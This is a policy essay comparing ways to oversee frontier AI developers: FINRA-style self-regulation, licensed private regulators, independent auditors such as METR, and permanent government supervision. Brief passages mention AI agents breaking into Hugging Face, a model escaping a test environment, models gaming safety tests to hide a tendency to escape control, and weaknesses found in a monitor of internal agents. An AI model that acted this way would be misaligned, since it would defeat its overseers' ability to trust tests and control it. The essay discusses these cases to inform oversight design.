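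Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, answers that enforcement comes only after the harm. He argues that many private bodies set safety standards in advance, for products such as building materials and electrical goods, and that this would be hard to explain if later enforcement were enough.

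Whether AI companies can justify an agreement under competition law depends largely on what it covers. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models, or warning one another about a security flaw, leaves them free to compete and should be easy to defend. Agreeing when to release models, or how fast to improve them, is much closer to what the law forbids. If the public needs a slower pace, a statute could impose one on every company without any private agreement, and voters could hold someone responsible for it. A waiver from competition law would be quicker, but to avoid simply permitting a cartel, it would need an official present at the companies' meetings, published minutes and an expiry date.

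The question will matter more if the companies build common institutions. In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in October that the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. The September accord largely avoids antitrust trouble because each company promises only to run its own controls. For the same reason, it does not address the pace of development, which Amodei had wanted the companies to agree on.

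## An industry-funded regulator supervised by government

The nuclear industry's own institute could change managers' behaviour largely because a public regulator backed it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) formalises that arrangement by putting the industry's own rule-maker under a government agency. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the United States relies on SROs in futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The best known is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, on which Demis Hassabis modelled his plan.

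### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms that trade shares and other securities for the public. It dates from 2007, but the model goes back to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026) presents the act as President Franklin Roosevelt's alternative to a federal takeover of finance.

Congress has generally required brokers to belong to a self-regulatory organization (SRO) since 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA's members fund it through fees. Its board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules and can add to or delete them.

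If a brokerage keeps buying and selling shares in a pensioner's account just to earn commissions, FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records, and its enforcement staff can bring a case. If the firm contests the charge, a panel inside FINRA decides the case and may impose a fine or, in serious cases, expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. It cannot escape this process by resigning from FINRA without giving up most of its business. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are not subject to any comparable oversight.

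### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. It would work as follows:

1. The body sets score thresholds on a group of tests. A model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
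3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Sharing is voluntary at first. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

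Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. He told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, including Turing Award winners, and seats for industry, government and open-source developers (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

The companies would help design the first tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, as a student can memorise an exam paper without understanding the subject. Hassabis also proposes revising the tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first, and replacing any that have become too easy.

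The most ambitious part of the plan is a power to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on self-regulation in AI, and Thomas would have Congress exempt safety coordination. But Hassabis does not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. A company about to release a better model would want to delay the slowdown, while one that had fallen behind would welcome it, so the companies' representatives on the board should not make the decision.

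### The Treasury proposal

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the SEC (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was meant to appeal both to banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and to AI companies frustrated by the government's sudden interventions. The regulator's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

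Hassabis's proposal had unusually broad support. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Some of them may have had quite different regulators in mind, since nobody had settled who would sit on the board or what would happen to a company that failed a test.

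The administration then drafted an executive order creating an SRO for frontier AI companies, but the effort stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's (2026) *US still pinning down AI approach*, published on 28 August. A month later the president and the companies signed the voluntary accord instead. Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be working by the end of the year, but by early December the government had not created one.

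### FINRA's record

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly.

Some invented figures illustrate Bennett's complaint. Suppose full compliance costs a firm $20 million a year, and a firm that cuts corners is caught once every three years and fined $15 million. The fines average $5 million a year, so breaking the rules saves the firm $15 million a year. The fine would have to exceed $60 million before complying became cheaper. A frontier AI company might gain far more than that by releasing a model a month early, so fines of this size would not deter it, and an AI regulator would need the power to delay a release.

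The most specific charge against FINRA concerns brokers with a history of misconduct. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. It based its count on public records of customer complaints, regulatory action and links to brokers from firms that regulators had expelled.

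The finding looks bad for FINRA but is not conclusive. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. FINRA's rule also gives a firm that meets the criteria for the first time one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff. FINRA could therefore argue that the threat of the label worked without FINRA imposing any restrictions. That defence would be convincing if most of the 13 firms had dismissed their riskiest brokers.

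Even if FINRA was too lenient, that would not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless a critic could also show that its member firms caused the leniency. A government agency might not have done better. Both the SEC and FINRA's predecessor, on whose board Bernard Madoff had served, inspected his firm without discovering his fraud. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, gives FINRA some credit for the success of American capital markets compared with Europe's, but the two differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence of FINRA's effect.

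### The comparison with credit ratings

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators is how credit-rating agencies made money before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank selling bonds backed by thousands of mortgages would pay an agency to judge how safe the bonds were. Investors relied on the rating, but the bank chose the agency, so a strict agency risked losing business to a more lenient one. The agencies gave their highest rating to many bonds that later collapsed.

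FINRA's members also pay for their own oversight, but they cannot switch to another regulator. That removes the most dangerous part of the rating agencies' arrangement, at least once membership is compulsory. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a company that disliked its results could stop sharing models.

Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the brokerage industry. If 3,200 brokers paid FINRA equal fees, it would lose about 0.03 per cent of its income when one left. If five AI companies split a $300 million budget equally, each would pay $60 million and could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the regulator's funding, which might make the regulator reluctant to fail a model.

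Thomas proposes funding the regulator through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A statute would set the minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing. Some of these providers, including Google, also develop frontier models, so the money would not be entirely independent of the industry. But the legal minimum would prevent any company from cutting the regulator's budget in retaliation for an unwelcome finding.

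### Few members and a weak supervisor

FINRA can expel a small broker without much effect on the market or on its own board. An AI regulator would have a few very powerful members, and expelling one could remove a product that millions of people and companies use. The members would also have a strong interest in where the frontier threshold was set, because it would determine who bore the costs and who voted on the rules. Thomas therefore has the supervising agency set the threshold.

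He would also have the member companies elect the industry's governors together, so that no company was guaranteed a seat. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. This might keep out cranks and political appointees, but it would also let the companies block anyone they thought too strict. If most of the industry governors come from two or three companies, the harm from that veto seems to outweigh the benefit of having the industry's respect.

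Finding a qualified supervisor is a bigger problem. The SEC understands share trading well enough to notice when FINRA gets something wrong, but it lacks the technical skill and security clearances to judge tests of hacking or biological risks. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, but the SRO would in practice supervise itself unless Congress greatly strengthened CAISI.

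Thomas's main argument for an SRO is practical. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's budget. Congress could let a public agency pay such salaries and adopt rules quickly, but he points out that it has repeatedly given this freedom to SROs and never to a direct regulator.

His design also addresses the risk that the SRO writes one undemanding set of rules and then stops. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date and, if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one, write its own. The companies would usually prefer to draft the rule themselves, which gives them a reason to do it properly. But the threat works only if the supervisor has people who could write a sensible rule.

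FINRA also mostly checks firms' past conduct, and an investor who loses money to a dishonest broker may get some of it back. In an earlier Lawfare article, Thomas argued that AI could cause irreversible harm and so needed tests before release. FINRA's experience offers only limited guidance for the testing his AI regulator would have to do.

### Five questions about the design

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom formerly advised American agencies on AI, think a body modelled on FINRA could work if its founders answered five questions before creating it.

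Having more public governors than industry governors helps keep the regulator independent of the companies that pay for it, but public governors may acquire new conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts, each funded separately. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

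This goes further than Hassabis's proposal, in which a standards body funded mostly by industry would set and run the tests. It is probably the best protection against the kind of conflict of interest that rating agencies have, but neutral money is scarce. Congress has given CAISI little money, and some of the best-known donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic. Public funding under a multi-year statute would be better than philanthropy, though it would expose the standards to political shifts in Congress.

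The regulator would also have to handle national security risks. Its testers could discover a new way to break into a power station, whereas FINRA examiners don't normally come across state secrets. Its early access to every leading company's models would also make it an attractive target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to pass intelligence about threats to testers so they know what to look for, without letting the government write the tests. That separation may be hard to maintain, because testers who don't know the secret reason for a request can hardly refuse it.

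People outside the industry and the security agencies may not accept the regulator's findings if it never studies subjects that worry them, such as jobs, privacy or inequality. Nguyen and colleagues propose protecting funds for such assessments and reserving seats for public interest groups and allied governments. These changes would give more people a stake in the institution, but they could also bring disputes about employment into decisions on whether a model can help to make a weapon. It would therefore be better to publish the social assessments separately than to make every release depend on them.

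The regulator would need access to models and people who can test them. Companies now usually grant access one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose contracts lasting several years that tie access to funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The contracts would also cover models that companies use only internally. They would be clearly better than relying on goodwill, but a company might still break one and pay damages if a launch was worth billions. A statute requiring access would make this harder. To recruit testers, Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in exchange for public service, like those the intelligence agencies offer. They also suggest rules on conflicts of interest, so that testing is more than a step towards a job at an AI company.

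Test scores carry uncertainty that testers often leave out, and a model may change after passing. Nguyen and colleagues want the regulator to certify a company's safety procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and to acknowledge that its early findings are provisional. Hassabis's 30-day review is closer to the one-time assessment they criticise. But certifying procedures alone would be risky, because a company with excellent paperwork could still build a dangerous model. Combining the two approaches, with a test before release and checks afterwards, works better than using either alone.

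### From voluntary to compulsory

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to the voluntary start of Hassabis's plan. He saw the practical case for it, but told reporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, as Kahn reports. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

Hassabis has a reasonable argument for starting with voluntary tests, because a compulsory test that doesn't work could block safe models and miss dangerous ones. But his condition for making the tests compulsory, that they prove effective and robust, is vague. A company that wanted to keep them voluntary could always ask for another year of research. The companies would also supply much of the evidence on whether the tests worked.

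In American finance, the move from voluntary to compulsory membership took 45 years. Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor in 1938 but did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. Joseph Hoefer, who wrote the Washington Examiner article, uses this history to argue for beginning voluntarily and learning what works, but the history supports Bengio's objection at least as well. A statute could make testing compulsory after, say, 18 months unless Congress voted for a delay. This would give the testers time to learn without letting the companies decide when the trial ended.

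Hoefer also proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would make legislators notice a regulator that had become a cartel. It would also give the companies a regular chance to get rid of a strict regulator, since they would only have to block the renewal.

### Private experts and public power

A private body that could keep a frontier model off the market would hold considerable power over its members. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts generally allow private bodies to help with regulation as long as public officials keep the final say. But an essay at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that no nondelegation doctrine rules out private regulators as such.

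Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examines what this means for AI in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government knows less about AI than the companies do, its procedures are slow or arbitrary, and its institutions are poorly suited to the research that good tests require. But he considers the case incomplete, because supporters may underestimate the recurring failures of private oversight bodies and the constitutional barriers these bodies face.

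The brokerage firm Alpine Securities has tested those barriers in court. FINRA tried to expel it through a fast procedure, but a federal appeals court stopped the process in July 2023 while the case continued, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (2024)*. In 2024 the court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the decision. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA's existence. An AI body could therefore probably recommend blocking a model, but a public agency would have to review the decision before it took effect.

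Ryan (2026) argues that FINRA and similar bodies deprive people of jury trials, use private prosecutors without enough supervision, and raise problems over how their officers are appointed. *Between Contract and Command (2026)* replies that critics wrongly treat FINRA as a public agency when its authority over members rests on contract. That defence would be weaker for an AI body, because a company that must join by law to sell its product has little choice about agreeing to the terms.

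Presidential control makes the problem harder, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can dismiss the leaders of most regulatory agencies. Thomas sees an SRO as a way round this, since its board is private and the president cannot remove its governors. But an SRO is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge when its government supervisor has more control over it, and the president controls the supervisor. To limit political pressure, Thomas would let the supervisor change rules only on specified subjects, require it to give reasons, and allow the SRO to challenge it in court. These protections are sensible, but they would slow the SRO down, and speed is its main attraction.

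An essay for the Cato Institute (2026) shows how this happened in finance. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William Douglas, wanted the exchanges to govern themselves, with the government ready to step in if needed. Self-regulation repeatedly fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. According to the essay, some of this added control was justified, but an AI regulator with broad powers would follow the same path and become as slow as an ordinary agency.

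The Cato Institute essay therefore proposes splitting the job. Several specialised private bodies would test models, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. One working on hacking might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one on biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards. Only a public agency could force a company to disclose information, or block a release without further review. This divides power better than giving every function to a single private body, but frontier models are general, and specialists might miss a dangerous combination of abilities that spans their fields. Companies might also look for the most lenient body, as the essay acknowledges.

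Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), he argues that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but could not replace public oversight, and he worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. An SRO confined to testing would avoid much of that danger, but the government would still need officials who understood the results well enough to overrule the testers, and it currently has very few.

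## Licensed private regulators and independent auditors

FINRA's monopoly prevents its members from switching to a more lenient regulator, but it also prevents the public from turning to a better one. Some reformers would prefer several private regulators that compete for clients under government licences. Others want only independent auditors, who check whether companies follow rules written by others. Either arrangement could bring in skills that governments lack, but a company that chooses its own regulator or auditor has a motive to choose a lenient one.

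### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the best-known plan for competing regulators, first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated.

Hadfield and Clark see two faults in current approaches to regulating AI. Legislatures cannot turn a goal such as fairness into technical requirements quickly enough, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies, where engineers make political choices that voters cannot overturn. Members of the public may not even be able to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

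Their alternative works as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the result.
3. The law requires every company in the industry to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The company can choose among them and can switch.
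4. The regulator writes rules for its clients, monitors them and penalises breaches. It may also build technology for the job, such as software that searches a car's data for dangerous driving.
5. The government keeps checking the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" firm, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license only firms whose tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such a weapon. The panel would define "high confidence" and refine the standard as it learned more.

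Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will draw investment into testing. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to detect a dangerous ability could start a company to sell the method to developers. A civil servant with the same idea would have less money to develop it and less to gain if it worked.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's version, which draws heavily on theirs, is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that it met high standards of safety and security. The body would audit the developer every year. In return, people harmed by someone's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

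The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes a test environment and harms outsiders. A certificate would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in.

Ball argues that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that an AI model is a similarly general tool. He fears that without some protection from liability, judges and juries with no technical knowledge will write the first safety standards case by case, after accidents. But a developer can train its model to refuse to help with fraud, while a phone company has no comparable control over what its customers say.

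Ball also notes that only about half of the money from American injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. That comparison counts against his plan, because the vaccine scheme has a fund to pay victims and his does not. A person harmed by a misused model would have to recover the money from the criminal. He would accept a narrower version in which full protection ended at, say, $500 million of damage. Above that, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise.

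In 2025 California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supported it. The state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models. Originally, the bill gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage caused by those models. That was broader than Ball's protection, which applies only to misuse by others. The bill also put a law office in charge of judging the certifiers, whereas Ball wanted a commission that included technical officials.

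SB 813 stalled in the California Senate's appropriations committee. SB 53, which the state passed that year, requires developers to publish their safety practices but not to hire an auditor. Congress has not created a licensing system for private AI regulators either, and the outside audits that six companies promised at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary.

### The most lenient regulator

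If private regulators compete for clients, a regulator that approves models in two days may win business from one that takes a month. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because each would have to achieve the government's required result to keep its licence. Regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

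Licensed private regulation works best where the government can measure results often. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for a lax regulator's clients to stand out within months, but an AI catastrophe would be rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients had a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, and a lax regulator's clients had a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one would have a 90 per cent chance, so officials could hardly tell them apart.

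The government would therefore have to judge how well each regulator tested models, as the expert panel in the biological weapons example would. It would need its own experts to do that. Hadfield and Clark accept that their proposal would reduce this need but not remove it.

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a private regulator's licence for negligence, every developer the regulator had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful companies would then avoid a regulator with careless clients.

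This would deter them only if the protection were worth enough. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a company $30 million a year in tests and delays, and has a one in fifty chance each year of losing its licence. On average, the company would gain by choosing that regulator unless losing the protection would cost it more than $1.5 billion. A company that expects few lawsuits might take that chance. The commission might also hesitate to act against a body that certified most of the industry, because doing so would expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once.

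The small number of frontier companies is another problem. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, but there are only about five to ten frontier developers. They acknowledge that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market in regulators. For frontier AI, the plan might create as many regulators to supervise as there are companies, and each regulator might fear losing its only large client.

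### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Another way to prevent companies from choosing a lenient examiner is to take away the choice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, but each factory picked and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

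- The researchers, not the factory, assigned the auditor, and did so at random.
- A common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, so a factory could not withhold it.
- A separate team went back to some of the factories and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors wanted to please their clients.

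Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more honest under the new ones, so incentives seem to have mattered more than character.

The factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other factories, a modest change given how much factories normally differ. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose managers had good reason to fear an honest report because the state's pollution board could shut a factory down.

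The trial changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. It is still the best available evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor.

The common pool would be the easiest feature to copy for AI, through a compulsory levy like the one Thomas proposes for an SRO. A second team could also repeat some tests, such as an attempt to break into a simulated network, and check whether a company had run the tests it described.

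Assigning auditors at random would help less in frontier AI than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few companies. An auditor who angered one factory owner in Gujarat had hundreds of others to work for, but an AI auditor would soon return to the same company and might hope for a job there. The companies would also have to show their most valuable secrets to people they had not chosen, so every auditor on the list would need very good security.

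The most important difference is what auditors measure. Smoke contains a definite amount of particles, so a second team can find out whether the first one lied. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour because training taught it to game them. A second team could then repeat the test perfectly and reach the same wrong answer. For this kind of risk, Gujarat's rules could make auditors more honest without making their findings more accurate.

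### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. At Boeing, about 1,500 people belonged to the unit that did this work. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

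The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure".

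Delegation does not explain everything that went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. Public officials themselves then made the mistake of letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. Delegation had also coexisted with a very good safety record. Large American airlines had recently gone nine years without a passenger dying in an accident.

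Hadfield and Clark blame the failure largely on underfunded oversight, and note that government inspectors had repeatedly warned about it before the crashes. Under their plan, independent firms would do the certifying instead of the manufacturer's staff. That should reduce the pressure on individual employees, whose promotions would no longer depend on the manufacturer, though their firm would still want to keep the manufacturer as a client.

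But independence would not solve the FAA's staff shortage, which was partly why it delegated work and also made it harder to notice what Boeing had left out. A government that licensed private AI regulators because it could not test models itself would be just as easy to mislead. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees act for it and banned companies from interfering with them. It did not end delegation, which suggests that legislators saw no practical alternative.

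### Who audits AI companies

Frontier AI has no established auditing profession. Small specialised groups such as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, do much of the work. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also works with Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

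According to Anthropic, an evaluator needs expertise and independence, meaning it should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic and helps its own clients use Claude. It is too large to need Anthropic's money, but it would prefer its clients to think Claude is safe.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments. It does accept free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use, and in its latest review it used them mostly to analyse data. These are a small favour compared with an auditor's fee. METR depends on the companies much more for access than for tokens, because it cannot assess a company that refuses access.

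The terms of access vary. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, which can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

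People who can assess frontier AI companies have often worked at them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. That experience helps her understand the companies, but it also creates a risk of cultural capture.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's latest work at Anthropic shows how much an independent auditor can learn without legal powers. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to finding out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team conducted about fifteen interviews at the company and studied internal data. The size of the speedup matters for any system of audits, because a yearly check becomes less useful as models improve faster.

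METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

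Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, since a report meant to warn the public about fast progress should not help rivals go faster. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the difference from the redacted report.

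As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a report that only looks complete, because readers know, for example, that estimates of algorithmic progress are missing, and can judge how much they must take on trust.

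Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The company may have had a harmless reason, but factories in Gujarat could not limit their audits in this way.

METR still criticised Anthropic in public. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a much less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's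 own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. They could not have known how uncertain the company was without access to the private version.

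METR (2026) had already objected in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a survey of too few people. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after that criticism, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company frankly without losing access.

Relying on every company to behave this way would be unwise. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. No law required METR to disclose this, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet.

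Anthropic's reason for the redactions would not justify hiding the evidence from a public official with a legal duty to keep it secret. A law could require companies to give such an official the auditor's full report, and the official could say publicly whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions. The same law could let the auditor decide what to examine.

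## A public agency with permanent supervisors

An official with a legal right to read an auditor's full report would still learn only what the auditor thought to examine. Bank regulators go further by assigning their own staff to the largest banks year-round. Those staff can demand internal documents, question employees and tell the bank to change its practices. This is called supervision, and some researchers and legislators want a public agency to oversee frontier AI in much the same way.

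### Wills's case for supervision

Peter Wills makes the best-developed argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI. He defines supervision as wide powers to obtain information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. A legislature would forbid companies to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on each company's safety measures and test results, and could then ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

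Suppose a company lets an unreleased model run experiments on the company's own servers. Legislators did not foresee this, so no rule covers it. An inspector who enforces fixed rules can do nothing, but a supervisor who hears about the experiments at a weekly meeting can ask how the company would notice if the model misbehaved, suggest limits on what it may access, and turn the suggestion into an order if the company refuses. Supervision therefore extends to unreleased models. It also fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea that the law should cover companies instead of particular models, since supervisors study how a whole organisation makes decisions.

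In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions, but each of those judgments is open to objection.

The claim that nothing else would work is the hardest to establish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) starts from the same premise as Wills, that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, but concludes that governments should begin by requiring transparency. Wills could reply that published safety plans do not help much if nobody can check them, and that lawsuits are a poor remedy for a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns. But no country has tried compulsory audits of frontier developers for long enough to show that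 they fail. Companies may also not know in advance what will satisfy their supervisor, a problem that published rules avoid.

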